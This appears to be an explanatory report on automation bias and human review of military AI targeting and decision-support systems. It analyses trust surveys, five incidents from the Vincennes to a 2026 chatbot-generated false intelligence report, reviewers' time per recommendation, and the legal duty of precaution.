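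Before the cadet experiment, Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for junior military personnel because they saw no reason why the two groups should identify aircraft differently. The cadets had much higher practice scores and a lower error rate than the public, which is evidence against that assumption and a reason for caution about applying other civilian experiments to armed forces.

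### What officers say they trust

Other studies measure how much military personnel trust AI, without giving them advice to accept or reject. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers, most aged 36 to 55, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, then rated their trust in nine versions of it. The versions varied at random in nine respects, such as accuracy, purpose and the number of civilians killed.

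Officers rated their trust in the most accurate technology at 0.70 on average and in the least accurate at 0.59, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). They also trusted technology that shared control with a person (0.68) more than fully autonomous technology (0.59), and trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. International or American regulation raised trust. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia also had it.

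Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Trust was 0.47 for technology with the highest number of civilian casualties, 0.31 lower than for technology with the lowest number. This drop was nearly three times the effect of moving from the lowest to the highest accuracy.

Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines, contrary to what some scholars have claimed. The survey supports this conclusion about officers' opinions, but not about their behaviour. It gave officers the number of civilians who would die, which nobody knows when software recommends a target. The questions also concerned technology for tasks such as strikes and communications, so they are only indirectly relevant to advice given to a commander. Lushenko expects similar considerations to apply at every level of command, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with scenarios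 written for strategic decisions.

Some of the officers' comments show why a person's general attitude to AI is a poor guide to whether their reliance on it is justified. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that would be algorithm aversion, though the same officer accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. Another wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy before trusting a strike system that no person was accountable for. But as with gearbox alerts, a system that is 95 per cent accurate overall can still raise mostly false alarms when real targets are rare.

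Officers may also use systems they distrust. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke, Lushenko said that senior officers had learned to support technologies they don't trust because military leaders present them as essential for staying ahead of an enemy. He also said his research with Sparrow showed that cadets could be trained to trust teams in which AI directs people. Henschke replied that whether people trust a system is separate from whether it deserves their trust. Training that only raised trust would increase reliance on a poor system.

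The West Point experiment provides limited evidence on how well attitudes to AI predict behaviour. Cadets expressed more caution about AI than civilians did, and on balance they disagreed that it was more accurate than people, while civilians agreed. But in the statistical model, participants' beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. An armed force that surveyed its staff's trust in AI might therefore learn little about which of them would catch the AI's mistakes.

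Willingness to use a machine can also depend on what is at stake. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. The soldiers were choosing between aircraft rather than responding to advice, but their preference suggests that people may become less willing to rely on machines when lives are in immediate danger, a reaction that an experiment would miss if nobody could be hurt.

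Research outside the United States has also focused on attitudes. Lushenko reports that a 2025 study of senior British officers found that they weighed considerations similar to those of the Americans. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, drew on a survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes earlier work on Australian and Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental, so that work can't establish what makes soldiers trust a machine more or less.

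### Testing planning staffs and mechanics

Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds resembles the work of an air defence crew more than that of a planning staff. The Nellis trials used a more realistic planning task, but their published results cover the speed and quality of plans, not how often crews accepted bad advice. Researchers could measure this by putting a known flaw in some of the software's plans, such as a heat-seeking weapon assigned to a target under cloud, and recording how many flawed plans each staff approved and how many sound ones it rejected. If a language model wrote the plans, the experiment could also show whether confident prose makes flaws harder to notice.

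None of these studies tested mechanics, and the USS Mason demonstrations were not a controlled experiment. A controlled experiment with mechanics would be easier to score than one on command decisions. Researchers could give mechanics sensor readings from gearboxes that a depot had already inspected, along with alerts that were sometimes wrong. Some damaged gearboxes should have no alert, so that the experiment would also measure errors of omission.

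Such experiments need many cases if the software's error rate is realistic. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between cadets and civilians, where one group follows wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and the other 18 per cent. They need about 180 cases of wrong advice in each group, assuming that the cases are independent. That means 360 cases per group if the software is wrong half the time, and 18,000 if it is wrong once in 100 cases. Researchers can reduce the total by planting errors more often, but participants may then come to expect them and check more carefully than they would at work.

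## Five cases tested for over-reliance

In the experiments on military users, mistakes had no consequences, but four of the five cases below involved deaths, and the fifth might have led to a clash between the United States and China. The account of each case covers the system's output, what people did with it, what they could have checked in the time available, and whether automation bias, algorithm aversion, bad data or an organisational rule best explains the error. All five became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often people over-rely on such systems.

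Official inquiries established most of the facts about the two older cases. Most of what is known about the other three comes from unnamed soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists.

### The USS Vincennes and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis air defence system was tracking the aircraft by radar.

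Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's official inquiry, had the data that Aegis recorded. The recordings establish that the airliner climbed steadily after take-off and transmitted a civilian identification code. The crew's reports in the last minutes were very different:

| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude near the time of firing | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,000 feet, climbing |
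| Speed | 445 knots | 380 knots |
| Identification code | A military code associated with F-14s | A civilian code only |

The inquiry attributed the false altitude reports mainly to stress and "scenario fulfillment". Once crew members believed they were facing an F-14, they unconsciously made the information fit that belief.

Accounts still differ on what individuals saw on their displays. Several crew members said they had seen or heard a falling altitude. A later explanation involves the track numbers the crew used to call up data on each aircraft. The airliner's number changed during the encounter, and its old number passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received correct data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

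The military code probably came from another aircraft too. The inquiry thought that after the airliner left Bandar Abbas airport, which fighters also used, an operator had kept his identification equipment set to the airport's position. The equipment could then have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Some checks were unavailable or failed. American warships couldn't listen to civilian air traffic control and sent most of their warnings on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The flight had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with a timetable.

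But checking the altitude again would have taken only seconds. The airliner had gained about 1,700 feet a minute on average, so two readings 15 seconds apart would have differed by more than 400 feet. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and the smaller displays showed only the current figure, not whether it was rising or falling. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look at ways to display changes in altitude. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

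The best explanation is that the crew saw what they expected to see, on displays that made the mistake easy. This was not automation bias, since the crew would have spared the airliner if they had followed the recorded data more closely. At most, the operator who reported the military code trusted one reading too much. It was not algorithm aversion either, because nobody decided to reject the data.

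The inquiry's account is limited because the Navy was investigating its own ship. The published version left out the Vincennes's presence in Iranian waters, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992. Iranian officials have called the attack deliberate. These disputes concern blame for the encounter more than the altitude data.

### Patriot's false missiles in 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from Iraq, killing its two crew members. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that label were too broad. The battery's crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an electronic query and received no reply, so the crew fired.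 The Tornado's transponder, which should have replied, had probably lost power.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

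It is less clear that they should have waited, given what they knew. Suppose a real missile would have killed five soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Firing would then kill fewer people on average if the chance of a real missile were above two in seven, about 29 per cent. The crew had little basis for estimating that chance. According to the board, their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms.

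False alarms were also a serious problem because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, almost half the number of real missiles engaged.

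Two more incidents followed. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone. Then, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had misidentified the fighter as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but nobody ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

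The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission by acting on a wrong classification. Automation bias may have contributed, but the Army's operating practice and training explain more. The Defense Science Board found that the Army used Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust its software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. With one minute to act, a crew that followed this training might have fired even without automation bias. If Scharre's account is right, the F/A-18 case fits automation bias even less well, because no operator weighed the software's identification and then chose to fire.

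### Lavender and the 20-second check

The evidence about Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is much more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the army could then attack, often at home.

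The officers said the army had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. It then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called his role a "rubber stamp". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, treats this as a case in which overreliance may have killed civilians.

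If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. +972's sources said that these included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Checking the target's sex would miss most of these errors. If women made up a fifth of those wrongly marked, the check would catch about 740 of the 3,700.

The army had time for a better check. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working eight hours a day could complete in 39 days. Officers could also usually put off a doubtful decision, unlike a crew with a missile about to hit its position.

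The Israeli military denies the central claim. It told journalists that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an army can have such a rule while some units ignore it under pressure. Six officers' accounts of what they saw can't establish how every unit worked. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would be much better evidence, but the army has not published any.

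If +972's account is right, an organisational rule explains the officers' approvals better than automation bias does. By that account, the army's commanders knew of an error rate of about 10 per cent and accepted it, and the officers reviewing the names followed that policy. The objection to such a policy is that it tolerated too many deaths, not that it misjudged the software's accuracy. Automation bias would describe an officer who had time to examine a doubtful name and permission to reject it, but approved it because Lavender had marked it. If the military's account is right, this case provides no evidence of over-reliance.

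### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

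The fullest account of how the school was destroyed is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources, unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's own investigation, said the target database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

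At least one American analyst reportedly noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a New York Times report that the planners' satellite images were about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. Either the planners' images were older than reported, or they did not show the site clearly enough, or someone misread them.

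Central Command entered the site into Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff also expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing points to a software fault.

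Maven's role therefore remains uncertain. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But no public evidence shows whether Claude processed the Minab entry, or whether any AI component raised its priority. Staff using spreadsheets could have made the same mistake with the same database. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, long before Maven, also involved a database with an out-of-date address.

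Speed and scale still mattered, because even very rare errors become likely when a force attacks many targets. If one entry in 1,000 is out of date in a way that would endanger civilians, a force that strikes 1,000 targets would hit one such place on average.

The staff had more time than an air defence crew because the site was fixed and on a list that planners prepared before the war, although the Trump administration's demand for a huge opening attack shortened the time for finalising that list. Comparing the entry with a recent satellite image would probably have raised doubts. If each comparison took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person more than 12 working weeks. Central Command had recently cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, and officials said that no member of such a team had reviewed the site. Such reviews had become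 routine but were not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

Bad data is the best-supported explanation, because the site was misclassified before anyone entered it into Maven. Organisational choices made the mistake harder to catch. Automation bias also fits part of the case if the officials are right. A planner would have made an error of omission by assuming that the intelligence was current because Maven had raised no warning, when Maven wasn't set up to give one. But Bloomberg's account doesn't establish that the staff who held this belief handled the Minab entry.

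The Pentagon's investigation might show how far US staff relied on Maven. It began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the 2026 elections at the earliest. The only published official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report. The mission's conclusion concerns what the United States should have checked, and doesn't settle how much its staff depended on the system.

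### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the events.

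According to CNN's account, which Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retell in detail, the error spread in five steps:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
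3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Officials treated it as ordinary intelligence and began preparing an interception. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped.

Two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about what might have followed, and a boarding could also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

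CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating notes that it is also unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot and how the officials found the error. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence about the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have confirmed or denied the story since. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese academics but no officials. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors, but gives no details.

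The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and asked which document or intercepted message supported it. The claim deserved such a check because it was so unusual. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons parts, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be true. If earlier intelligence had narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in 100 carried such parts, about 50 per cent of the alerts would be true, which is still weak support for boarding a Chinese vessel.

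There was probably also enough time to check. A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so it can't disappear in the minutes it takes to read a source document. The review that stopped the boarding also shows that a check was possible, and officials could have done it before the aircraft took off.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The label fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted a wrong answer on an important matter without checking it properly, which would be an error of commission. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

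The label of over-reliance on AI fits the officials who received the report much less well. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that they treated it as regular intelligence, and they apparently learned only during the late review that AI had helped to produce it. If they thought a person wrote it, overconfidence in AI can't explain their trust. They trusted the format and the analyst whose job was to check the contents. They may still have trusted the report too readily, since intelligence officers also make mistakes without AI, but the main failure at this stage was that they could not tell from the report where its central claim came from.

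### Which cases fit automation bias

Automation bias fits the analyst's use of the chatbot best. It may also explain part of the Minab strike and the Tornado shootdown. The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Was the system's output wrong? | Time available to check | Does automation bias fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Not the recorded altitude, speed or civilian code | Less than four minutes | No: the crew misreported correct data |
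| Patriot in 2003 | Yes, it classified aircraft as missiles | About a minute for the Tornado | Partly for the Tornado, but training to trust the software explains more |
| Lavender | Reportedly for about one name in ten | Usually long enough to delay a decision | Disputed: a rule fits better if +972 is right |
| Minab | Yes, it repeated an old classification | Days for the target list, years for the database | Possibly for some staff, but bad data came first |
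| Chinese ship | Yes, it misidentified the cargo | Probably hours or more | Yes for the analyst, but not for those who did not know about the AI |

None of the five is a clear case of algorithm aversion. The strongest example of automation bias depends on four unnamed sources. The Vincennes case has the best records, but it is not an example of automation bias. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, so telling the crew to be more sceptical of the computer would not have saved the airliner.

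## Does a human decision-maker contain the risk?

Decision support software causes harm only when a person acts on its mistakes, so many commanders regard it as safe as long as a person makes the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. This argument depends on four premises:

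1. The person sees enough of the evidence to notice a mistake.
2. The person has enough time to examine it.
3. The person can judge it independently of the machine.
4. The person is free to refuse.

All four conditions have to be true at once. Even with plenty of time, an officer can't find a mistake in evidence that never reaches the screen, or prevent the harm from a mistake they do find without being free to refuse.

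### What the reviewer can see

Decision support often gives officers access to more evidence. CSIS reports that Maven lets analysts move between drone video, radar and other sources on one map, where they once had to consult separate systems and even printouts. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesperson, said in a report carried by Jewish World Review that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification.

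But the screening also affects what the analysts verify. Blanchard and Bruun point out that software that ranks targets influences which ones its user notices, and that simplifying the battlefield is part of its purpose. Suppose a drone takes ten pictures of a building, two of which show children, and the software passes five to an analyst. Even if it picked the five at random, it would leave out both pictures of children 22 per cent of the time. If it picked the pictures that showed military vehicles most clearly, it might leave out both pictures of children more often.

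Military staff used to decide in separate steps what an object was, whether civilians were near it and which weapon to use. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s observations on a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, warns that one system can merge these steps into a single plan for an officer to approve or reject. The officer then decides only whether to trust the system, and may be unable to examine the assumptions behind the plan.

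Commanders have always relied on summaries from human staffs, who also filter and merge information, but a commander can ask a staff officer where a claim came from. Software can offer something similar if its developers attach sources to each recommendation and let users check it against independent information, as the ICRC recommends. Even then, the system has to contain the relevant information. The analyst who reportedly noticed the changes at the Minab school recorded them in a separate database, so even a careful reviewer who read only the target's record would not have found them.

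### Fourteen minutes for each recommendation

Software could give reviewers much more time to think. Maven's first head said analysts once spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, which would be 18 minutes in a ten-hour shift. Software that reduced data gathering to half the shift would leave five hours for analysis, almost 17 times as much. But if the headquarters also handled 17 times as many targets, reviewers would have about the same time for each.

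Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and has ten reviewers on duty throughout. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation. If the volume rises tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less than a minute and a half for each.

| Recommendations in 24 hours | Time for each with ten reviewers | Reviewers on duty needed to spend 30 minutes on each |
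|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 21 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 minutes | 209 |

With eight-hour shifts, the headquarters would need three people for every reviewer on duty, so the last row implies more than 600 reviewers.

The first volume is roughly the number of targets US forces struck on the opening day of the war with Iran, and the second is Maven's reported daily capacity. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, says that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

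However, the ten reviewers are an assumption, and these figures don't show how long anyone spent on a real target. Planners had prepared target lists before the war, so they had more than a day to check them. Forces also don't strike every target a system can process. In a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's AI chief stated that US forces used AI to attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day. At that rate, ten reviewers would have almost 29 minutes for each target.

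Reviewers can also have less time per recommendation than the average when many arrive at once. If half of the 1,000 recommendations arrive within four hours, the ten reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each.

A headquarters can use its time better by spending more of it on difficult cases. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are easy and take five minutes each, 99 minutes remain for each of the other 100. But this works only if someone can tell which cases are difficult. The database listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so it might well have passed as an easy case.

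Adding reviewers can't replace every kind of delay, because some delays allow new information to be collected. The ICRC cites US Army guidance that recommends "tactical patience", which means slowing down to reduce civilian casualties. Continued drone surveillance of a house may show that a family returns at six, which closer study of images taken at noon may not reveal.

### Judging work that officers no longer do

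A reviewer can reject the software's recommendation and still accept the assumptions behind it. In an example from the ICRC, a system predicts with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends attacking it with artillery. An officer who chooses to attack with an aircraft instead may feel independent, but has still accepted that the vehicle is a tank and that the force should attack it now. Another option would be to watch the vehicle for an hour. Developers can add waiting to the system's list of options, but they then have to decide how to rank it against a strike.

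Developers make some of these choices long before the officer uses the system. Blanchard and Bruun note that developers may have to define types of target while designing it. If the developers treat every man with a rifle as a combatant, a police officer carrying one will appear on the map as an enemy. The reviewer can correct this only if they know that the rule exists and that local police carry rifles.

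Officers may also lose the skill they need to judge the software's work. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that officers develop this ability through practice and that it weakens when they repeatedly defer to a machine.

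Staff work provides much of that practice. Suppose a junior officer prepares 40 target files a year for five years, 200 in all, before starting to review files prepared by others. If software prepares 95 per cent of the files, the next generation of reviewers will have prepared ten each. A trial with today's staff would not reveal the loss, because today's experienced officers learned to do the work without the software.

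This argument is plausible, but it rests on theory rather than measurements of officers' skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were wrong. That rate doesn't hold for every task, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice in only about 8 per cent of cases.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Kahn points out that early pilots had to work constantly to keep an aircraft steady, while modern pilots increasingly supervise systems that do it for them. She expects AI to similarly free military staff for higher-level choices, such as how to comply with the law. An officer can judge whether a fuel depot is worth attacking without being able to calculate an aircraft's range by hand. But recognising that a "depot" looks more like a school probably takes experience with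 many images, so armed forces have reason to keep some of that work for people, even if software does it faster.

### Who gets blamed for a delay

Officers can refuse to act on a machine's output even when the stakes are enormous. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not alert his superiors, as Keating recounts. People remember the case because Petrov was right. It doesn't show that most officers would refuse, or that those who did would usually be right.

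An officer with the formal power to refuse a strike may still expect to suffer for using it. The officer is personally blamed if a refusal lets a missile launcher escape, but can share the blame with the analysts, the developers and the commander who wanted a quick attack if an approved strike hits civilians. Blanchard and Bruun call this sharing of responsibility the "many hands problem" in their discussion of autonomous weapons, and expect similar difficulties with decision support.

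Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a reported launcher is a civilian lorry. The harm and the blame, in arbitrary units, are:

| Mistake | Harm done | Blame for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a strike on a civilian lorry | 10 | 2 |
| Refuse a strike on a real launcher | 3 | 3 |

Approving the strike has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and refusing it has 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the officer should refuse. But the expected blame is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for approving and 2.1 for refusing. An officer who wants to avoid blame will approve the strike, even after judging the evidence correctly. To remove this incentive, the armed force would have to raise the blame for a wrong approval from 2 to at least 7, or reduce the blame for a reasonable refusal.

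Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, just as they do when ships run aground. This could protect officers' freedom to reject a system's recommendations if the forces treated careless approvals as seriously as harmful delays. But if they punished every wrong approval, officers might reject good recommendations to protect themselves.

Records of rejected recommendations can help to show whether reviewers are really free to reject them. If tests find that 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they should reject at least 25 in every 1,000. If they reject none, they are either missing the errors or not acting on them.

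### What the law asks of people who plan attacks

In the law of armed conflict, the main treaty text on precautions before an attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers these duties part of customary law, which binds all states.

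The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* stresses that people must make these legal judgements and remain accountable for them. They may use software to help, as some armed forces already do to estimate civilian casualties. But in the ICRC's view, someone who relies on a single system's output to decide that a target is lawful is unlikely to have met the duty. Compliance therefore depends on how carefully a reviewer checks the available evidence, so approving a strike without looking at it can breach the duty even if the target proves to be military, and a careful reviewer may have met the duty even if the strike kills civilians by mistake.

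"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military situation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so the law could require much less checking from them than from planners with several days. But a headquarters can create its own shortage of time. If a commander decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day with ten reviewers, each reviewer has 14.4 minutes per target and may do everything feasible in that time. The commander also has a duty of precaution, and could have struck fewer targets or assigned more reviewers. How far this duty limits the pace of a campaign is debatable, because delay can also have military disadvantages.

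The same duty can be a reason to use AI. The ICRC suggests tools that would alert forces to civilians near a target or recognise the emblems that mark protected sites. A false alarm from such a tool would usually delay an attack rather than cause one. If the tool reliably found civilians whom officers missed, using it could be a feasible precaution.

States must also review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. The ICRC argues that this requirement covers decision support that affects how forces use weapons. Blanchard and Bruun describe the question as unsettled, so a state might carefully review a missile but not the software that recommends where to fire it.

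### When waiting for a person costs lives

People also make fatal mistakes without AI, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they misreported correct data. Delay can also kill. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI had cut the time it took warnings of Iranian threats to aircraft to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

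An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a warning that took that long could arrive after the aircraft had passed the danger. If a reviewer spent 14.4 minutes on each warning, the crew would lose most of the benefit. The general's figures don't show how many warnings were false, but a false warning will often lead only to a detour. It therefore makes sense to send such warnings straight to the crew but still require a careful check before a strike.

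Reviewers can also do harm by overturning good advice. A reviewer who rejects a correct warning of an incoming missile may leave troops undefended. This is an argument against having a person review every output, but not against checking a fixed target when there is time to do so.

### Where the main positions differ

US commanders' assurances mostly concern who has authority. Cooper told a Pentagon briefing in April 2026 that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Even if this is true of every strike, it doesn't show how much the reviewers saw, how long they had or how often they refused.

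Critics doubt that the review is more than nominal at this speed. In September, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Blanchard and Bruun describe the worst case, in which an operator passively approves recommendations and a decision support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. The critics' doubt is justified when ten reviewers face 10,000 recommendations a day. At 500 a day, a serious review is possible, but outsiders can't tell whether it took place unless they have data on staffing and refusals.

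Kahn agrees with the critics that a "human in the loop" can give a false sense of security, but she argues that armed forces can make reliance on AI justified through testing, training and better design, partly because they control their users more closely than most companies do. Brennan similarly wants analysts who know when to question the machine. This approach is strongest where armed forces can measure errors and let staff practise on known cases. Training helps much less when someone has 86 seconds and no access to the underlying evidence.

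The ICRC wants tighter limits, especially on systems that recommend attacks or make predictions. It asks states to preserve human judgement and allow enough time to deliberate, but accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users can't predict. China's defence ministry has warned that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death risks a "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. The Chinese military is nevertheless developing its own decision support.

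The campaign group Article 36 goes further than the ICRC. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. It argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered. A halt would prevent errors like those reported for Lavender, but it would also return staffs to the manual methods behind earlier mistakes, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Whether civilians would be safer depends partly on whether armed forces without AI would attack fewer targets or attack as many with poorer information.

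## How armed forces manage reliance on decision support

Armed forces that keep using decision support can reduce its errors or help its users catch them. The table lists the main ways to do this. Several have mostly been written about but not used, so the table separates what governments and researchers have written from what armed forces reportedly do.

| Measure | Error it mainly addresses | In writing | In practice | Evidence that it helps |
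|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Wrong advice | US law, allied policies | Air Force trials | Good for measuring software, thin for its users |
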